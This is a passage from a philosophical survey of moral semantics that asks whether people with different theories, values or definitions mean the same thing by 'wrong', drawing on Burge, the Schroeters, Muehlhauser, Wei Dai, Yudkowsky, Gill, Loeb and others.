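Khoo and Knobe argue that the participants' answers can be evidence about meaning even if the answers are false. Suppose one person says the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second, and someone elsewhere says it isn't. People who know no physics may think both could be right. They would be wrong about light, but their answer would still show that they understand "here" to mean a different place for each speaker. Similarly, someone who thinks Jim and the Pentar could both be correct may be mistaken about morality and still reveal how "wrong" works in English.

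The example also shows how much the answers depend on other beliefs. A physicist would say that one of the speakers must be incorrect, because the speed of light in a vacuum is the same everywhere, even though "here" depends on context just as much when a physicist uses it. Likewise, people who believe in a single correct moral code will say that one speaker must be incorrect, even if the standard for "wrong" depends on context. So the answers about classmates don't establish the univocal view.

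The opposite answer is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Someone may have picked up the theory that moral truth is "true for you" without ever using "wrong" that way. If she argues with vegetarians, changes her mind and says that she used to be mistaken, her theory may misdescribe what she does. Björnsson allows for this when he says that how people argue may matter more than what they say on reflection. A contextualist can reply that reflection reveals that seasons are relative to a hemisphere, since hardly anybody mentions hemispheres in ordinary talk about January. But we have independent reasons to accept the astronomy. Without them, we couldn't tell whether people who thought of Australia had remembered what "winter" means or had become confused.

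Dowell's doubt about judgements on imaginary languages applies to the Pentars, and perhaps to the Mamilons, but not to Sam. Linguists rely on native speakers to say whether two English sentences are consistent, and nobody has a better source of evidence about English. But linguists usually ask about many sentences and look for the rule that best explains the answers, rather than asking speakers one theoretical question about correctness.

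The stories also leave out the most relevant case, a dispute between people like Ana and Ben, who speak the same language, live among the same people and know exactly where their codes differ. Sam is an ordinary student whose code is never described, and the Mamilon and the Pentar are strangers with very different ways of life. Both a realist and a contextualist who appeals to the community's standard would expect people to say that Ana or Ben must be incorrect.

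## When speakers understand the words differently

Ana and Ben differ over which acts are wrong, but people can also differ over what "wrong" means. Suppose Ruth, Hugo and Clara live in the same town as Ana and Ben, and all three call theft wrong. Ruth says "wrong" means "forbidden by God". Hugo, an atheist, says it means "harmful". Clara has used the word all her life but can't define it.

If speakers' definitions settled what their words mean, these three wouldn't even agree about theft. Ruth would be talking about God's commands and Hugo about harm, and it would be hard to say what Clara was talking about. Ruth says working on Sundays is wrong and Hugo says it isn't, but they wouldn't be disagreeing either. He would only be saying that it is harmless, which she could accept, whereas in fact she will tell him that he is mistaken.

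Ruth and Hugo may instead have each stated a theory of wrongness. People can hold a false theory of something and still use the word for it with its ordinary meaning.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who knows that he has had arthritis for years, that it makes joints stiff and that it is better to have than liver cancer. But he thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

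The patient misunderstood the word "arthritis", but he and the doctor were both talking about the same disease. If he had meant "arthritis or something similar in the thigh", his fear would have been correct and the doctor would have had no mistake to point out.

Burge then imagines the patient living the same life, feeling the same pains and hearing the same words, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. There, the patient's word doesn't mean arthritis, and he may be right when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh." Nothing inside him has changed, so the difference in what he means and thinks must come from the people around him.

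If moral words work like this, "wrong" can mean the same for Ruth and Hugo even though at least one of them has misdescribed it. Clara can also use the word with that meaning without being able to define it, as many people do with "arthritis".

### Why there is no doctor for "wrong"

The patient gives up his belief because he expects doctors to know better than he does what arthritis is. Philosophers call this semantic deference. It fits moral words poorly, because people don't agree on any moral experts. Ruth might defer to her priest, for example, but Hugo won't. Robinson, in *Reflections on Moral Disagreement, Relativism, and Skepticism About Rules*, points out that secular societies have no moral counterpart to scientists, whose expertise other people can recognise and test, or to the International Rugby Board, which can simply lay down the rules of its game.

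The majority's understanding of "wrong" can't settle what the word means either. If Hugo learned that everyone else in town took "wrong" to mean "forbidden by God", he would probably conclude that they were all mistaken about morality. Schroeter and colleagues similarly say that people treat even a community's most entrenched moral views as open to correction. If the majority's understanding fixed the meaning of "wrong", the first person to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it would merely have been misusing the word.

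We are also slower to accuse people of misunderstanding moral words than other words. If someone calls a man with a full head of hair bald, we suspect that he doesn't know what "bald" means. But we don't think Ben misunderstands "wrong" when he says that eating meat isn't wrong. Pravato (2016), in *The Meaning and Use of Normative Language*, argues from this kind of asymmetry that there is no uniquely correct moral standard. On Pravato's theory, "wrong" is so vague that every case is a borderline case, and a moral sentence expresses many propositions, one for each possible standard. But the asymmetry has other explanations. If "wrong" is indefinable, as Moore thought "good" was, or if understanding it mainly means knowing its practical role, then people can understand the word perfectly and still misapply it.

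Shared principles might keep the meaning of "wrong" stable where experts can't. Ana and Ben agree about murder, cruelty and promises, and perhaps their agreement on these central cases fixes what the word means, while meat is a peripheral case. Robinson thinks this misdescribes such disputes. Suppose Don is walking on the gentle slope at the foot of Ned's hill, and they disagree about whether Don is "on" the hill. They both know what "hill" means, and they can settle the matter only by agreeing on where to draw a line. Ana and Ben wouldn't accept an arbitrary line, because each thinks the other is mistaken. Robinson prefers a hybrid view on which Ana and Ben make claims relative to different standards but also express opposed motivations.

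### Keeping to one topic

In *A third way in metaethics* (2009), Schroeter and Schroeter reject two common accounts of what it takes to understand a word like "right". According to Gibbard and Wedgwood, speakers must use the word to express their own motivations. According to Frank Jackson and others, they must grasp a particular criterion for recognising the property it stands for. Both accounts require all competent speakers to share some fixed way of using the word. Schroeter and Schroeter think speakers only need to take part in a shared practice of inquiry with the word.

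In a later paper, *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Kevin Toh explain how such a practice could give people a common topic. They argue that people think about the same topic when their thoughts and remarks are related in certain ways, even if they understand the topic differently. Ruth learned "wrong" from her parents and assumes that she is still talking about what they were talking about. She assumes that Hugo is talking about it too. If he describes an act that God seems to permit but that ruins someone's life, she takes this as a challenge to her view of wrongness rather than as a remark about some other subject.

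The Schroeters call this a jazz model of meaning. Jazz musicians can play a piece together without a score if they keep adjusting to one another. In this model, unlike in deference, no one has final authority over what a word means. Ruth is as ready to correct Hugo as to learn from him, and both can correct the dictionary.

It would count against a shared meaning if Ruth cared only about what God forbids, whether or not this is what other people call "wrong". It would also count against one if, after much effort, nobody could justify any single way of applying the word across the community. Schroeter and colleagues accept that this failure might be a reason to give each speaker a private meaning, but they would first consider whether a shared contextualist, relativist or expressivist meaning fitted better.

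Even if Ana intends to mean whatever Ben means, they may not both be trying to get the same thing right. Björnsson raises this objection in *The significance of ethical disagreement*, where he supposes that everyone who judges acts wrong intends to be concerned with whatever the others are concerned with. In arithmetic, this intention would give everyone the same subject. But people who call food tasty could have the same intention, and the best interpretation might still be that each is judging by their own taste. People jointly deciding what to do also keep to one topic, but they may not be describing anything.

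The Schroeters and Toh can also appeal to the purposes of moral practice, because they hold that the content of people's words is whatever would best serve the practice's core purposes. But Ana may think that the purpose of morality is to protect anyone who can suffer, while Ben thinks it is to let persons live together on fair terms. This problem is much like the one they raise for Plunkett and Sundell's account of "torture". They can reply that participants may misunderstand the purposes of their own practice, but they would still have to show that those purposes favour one answer about meat.

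### Taking speakers at their word

Some writers think we should accept the definitions that Ruth and Hugo give. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, compares moral questions with the old puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. Once people say which they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

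Muehlhauser treats moral words the same way. Suppose the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether a Northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism, and by "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The evidence suggests the welfare state is better. Suppose the theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means what a just and loving God approves of. Muehlhauser answers that no such God exists. By this method, Hugo's claim that theft is wrong is probably true and Ruth's is false.

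Clara gets no answer because she can't say what she means. Muehlhauser therefore calls the method "austere" metaethics. He contrasts it with "empathic" metaethics, which would study the mental processes behind Clara's question to find out what she is asking.

Wei Dai argued with Muehlhauser about this in the comments on *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. Muehlhauser proposed that, for the purposes of the austere method, a moral sentence means whatever its speaker would say it means if asked. On this view, if questioning showed that a speaker used "Murder is wrong" to mean "Murder is forbidden by Yahweh", the sentence would be untrue. Dai replied that the sentence doesn't mean this, even if the speaker thinks murder is wrong *because* Yahweh forbids it. Muehlhauser didn't share this intuition, but Dai had other arguments.

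People readily accept both senses of "sound", but they don't treat definitions of "right" this way. Suppose an egoist says that murdering Bob is right, and that by "right" he means "serving my interests". Ruth won't answer, "Well, in that case it's true." Dai thinks a better comparison is with the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Its defenders disagreed about fire with the chemists who explained burning by oxidation. A defender who said, "By 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston," would have been wrong about what his own word meant.

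Dai also imagines two board members of an institute that plans to build an AI. One says they should build an AI that follows moral duties, and the other says they should build one that aims at the best consequences. If each means only "required by my own moral theory", they have nothing to disagree about, but the institute still has to choose. If two people define "should" differently yet insist that they disagree, they must be mistaken about either the disagreement or what their sentences mean. Dai thinks they are more likely to be mistaken about what their sentences mean, because it is hard to say what moral words mean.

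These arguments aren't equally good. The board members might disagree only about what to do, which contextualists can accept. The chemists could point to a flame, whereas Ana and Ben have no agreed sample to settle what they are arguing about. But Dai's last argument is persuasive. People are often bad at defining words they use well, so a stated definition is weak evidence of meaning when it conflicts with everything else the speaker does with the word.

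Muehlhauser largely accepts this. He suspects that the definition people state for "ought" *never* matches what they intend by it, and he allows that a complete science of the mind might show that the two board members mean the same thing. His austere method is therefore better for clarifying a particular discussion than as a theory of what Ruth means. Dai doubts that studying the brain would necessarily reveal a meaning either. If someone programmed Eliza, an early chatbot, to print "murder is wrong", we could understand the program completely without finding anything that would make the sentence true.

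We could learn more about what Ruth means by "wrong" if she lost her faith. If she used the word to mean "forbidden by God", she should then conclude that nothing is wrong, as some believers say they would. But she might still condemn theft and say she had been mistaken only about what makes it wrong. In that case, "forbidden by God" was her theory of what makes acts wrong rather than what she meant by the word.

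### Taking speakers at their values

Clara has no definition of "wrong", but her values might determine what she means by it. In *The Meaning of Right*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) says that replacing the word "should" with what it stands for would take an enormous sentence. It would cover whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including the moral arguments that would change the speaker's mind if she heard them. Nobody can write this sentence down, because it is too long and we don't know everything that belongs in it.

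This may sound like the view that "right" means "whatever I value", but Yudkowsky rejects that view. He distinguishes two ways of understanding a word like "sexy":

- As a two-place word, it takes a person and an object, and asks whether the object suits that person's taste.
- As a one-place word, it takes only an object, and applies one particular standard of sexiness to it.

He thinks "right" is a one-place word. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, it still wouldn't be right for him to kill them, because the standard he means by "right" concerns whether people die, not what he wants at the time. His values determine which standard the word stands for, but they aren't part of what he says. In this respect the view resembles Dreier's speaker relativism.

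Yudkowsky can also explain Moore's open questions. Any short definition of "good", such as "pleasant", leaves out most of the standard, so we can always ask whether pleasant things are good. Ruth may also be mistaken about what she means by "wrong". If she would be horrified by a divine command to torture children, she doesn't use "wrong" to mean simply whatever God forbids.

The three ways of settling what Ruth means give different results for her claim that theft is wrong:

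| What settles the meaning | What Ruth says about theft | Could it be true if there is no God? |
|---|---|---|
| Her definition | God forbids it. | No |
| Her values, and the arguments that would move her | It fails the standard that these determine. | Yes, unless everything she values depends on God |
| The practice she shares with her neighbours | It has the property they are all inquiring into, if there is one. | Yes, unless that property turns out to be God's forbidding it |

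On Yudkowsky's view, Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "wrong" only if their values determine the same standard. He thinks there is a good chance of this among people with normal brains, because human minds are so alike. The views Ana and Ben argue over may be rough approximations of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He admits that they might still disagree after that. He also sees no reason why moral arguments should persuade every possible mind, such as one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

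A change of mind may reveal what Ben meant all along if an argument caused it, but it shouldn't count as doing so if the cause was a pill or a speech that flattered him. Yudkowsky says that what counts as an argument is itself part of the standard. But then Ana and Ben could differ about this as well. Ana might count a visit to a slaughterhouse as an argument, while Ben regards it as more like a pill.

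We could test the view by asking what Ana and Ben would do if they learned that no argument would ever make them agree. If Yudkowsky is right, they should conclude that they have been talking about different standards and stop contradicting each other. If they kept calling each other mistaken, and could explain why, that would be evidence that their values don't determine what "wrong" means.

### Mixed, incoherent or plural

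Perhaps no single account fits Ruth, Hugo and Clara. Gill (2009), in *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, questions the common mid-twentieth-century assumption that ordinary moral talk is uniform and definite enough to settle philosophers' disputes about it, such as whether moral judgements describe facts or express attitudes. According to *Problems for Michael Gill's semantic pluralism*, a student thesis, Gill thinks that people's assumptions about the nature of morality are part of what they mean by moral words. The meaning of "wrong" can therefore vary between people, and even for one person in different contexts. Ruth might use it to describe God's commands at church and merely to express disgust when reading the newspaper. Clara's use of the word may be too indefinite to count as either.

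Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that people with different assumptions about morality would then talk past each other. The thesis argues that the problem also affects disputes about morality itself. If Ruth says that what is wrong depends on God, and Hugo denies it, both are *using* the word "wrong", so on Gill's view they may not disagree about that either.

Evidence that people have different theories of morality wouldn't establish Gill's view, since Burge's patient had an odd theory of arthritis but meant the same thing by "arthritis" as everyone else. The sentence "Ruth and Hugo both think theft is wrong" may also count against the view, because it sounds normal but might sound like a joke if "wrong" had to carry two senses at once. If a single rule, such as Kratzer's, could explain all the apparent variation, Gill's view would lose much of its appeal.

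Don Loeb suspects that moral language is incoherent. Sayre-McCord (2014) explains in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* that Loeb thinks at least some people use moral words in a way that commits them both to the existence of objective moral facts and to their non-existence. Loeb argues that if there is no coherent account of what people are doing with these words, then they aren't talking about anything. He calls this position moral incoherentism. Sayre-McCord notes that, on this view, "wrong" might express a contradictory concept, like that of a round square, or no concept at all.

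Loeb wants careful studies of how people actually think and talk, both within and across cultures, because he doesn't think questionnaires about metaethics could settle the matter. Such studies would count against incoherentism if they showed that people contradict themselves only when they theorise. Clara may say "Who's to judge?" in the evening and argue fiercely about a theft the next morning. Her moral words may be incoherent, or she may just have a theory that misdescribes how she uses them, as some people who answer surveys do. In the same way, someone can hold contradictory views about what numbers are and still count correctly.

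Sayre-McCord doubts that evidence about ordinary speakers would matter as much as Loeb thinks. Suppose you wonder whether God exists, and someone proves that most people now use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. You would need new words for your question, but you would be no closer to an answer. Similarly, if most people turned out to use "wrong" for whatever violates prevailing social norms, philosophers could still ask what people who make genuine moral judgements mean by it. The evidence might show only that fewer people make such judgements than we thought.

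This could make any theory of moral language irrefutable, since its defenders could refuse to count anyone who didn't fit. Sayre-McCord replies that philosophers with opposed theories largely agree about which cases are central, and that a theory has to get those right. He also accepts that the evidence could still support some form of incoherentism. But his reply helps only a little with Ana and Ben. He says we treat people's differing commitments about a word as a reason to think they are talking about something else. If we exclude Ben on those grounds, everyone who remains will mean the same by "wrong" only because we have left out the people we were asking about.

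Francén (2016), in *Metaethical pluralism*, also challenges the assumption that one theory must fit all moral judgements. Some might be beliefs about objective facts, others beliefs whose truth varies from person to person, and others attitudes. A pluralist then has to explain what makes them all *moral* judgements, and Francén answers that they share a function. Coins, banknotes and bank balances are very different, but they are all money because of how people use them. In the same way, Ruth's belief about God and Hugo's belief about harm could both be moral judgements because they guide conduct and blame in similar ways.

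This would explain why we use one word for both, but not why Ruth and Hugo contradict each other, since two judgements can have the same function without being about the same thing. The view would be undermined if the judgements had no distinctive function in common, and Merli's recipe for counterexamples is one way to test this. It would also be undermined if one account covered all the cases, because there would then be no plurality to unify.

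### Would eventual agreement show shared meaning?

Several philosophers hope that future agreement can settle whether people mean the same thing now. If Ruth, Hugo, Ana and Ben would all eventually agree, perhaps they are already talking about one property. Merli's reply to Moral Twin Earth gave some weight to what improved versions of ourselves would think, but he has also argued that expecting people to agree eventually doesn't guarantee that their words refer to the same thing.

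People can come to agree because some of them have changed what they mean. British people call fried potato sticks "chips", and Americans use the word for what the British call crisps. If everyone used "chips" the American way after a century of watching the same films, that wouldn't show that a British cook who said "chips" in 1950 meant crisps. Moral words could change in the same way. If Ben's descendants condemn eating meat, they may have discovered something about what Ben called "wrong", or they may have started using the word as Ana does.

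Convergence may also depend on accidents. Perhaps Ben's community would adopt Ana's views if her people were richer, and hers would adopt Ben's if his people were. The communities would converge either way, but the two outcomes can't both reveal what "wrong" refers to today. Björnsson's point about reflective equilibrium applies here too, since people may use different procedures under that name.

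Some kinds of convergence would be much better evidence of a shared subject. Suppose the two communities had no contact, reasoned from their own starting points, and ended up with the same view of animals. Suppose also that at each step people changed their minds for reasons they already recognised as relevant. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had been inquiring into different things. This is roughly how we would argue that two laboratories had measured the same quantity. But this argument depends on how the communities came to agree, and we can't infer that from the mere prediction that they will.
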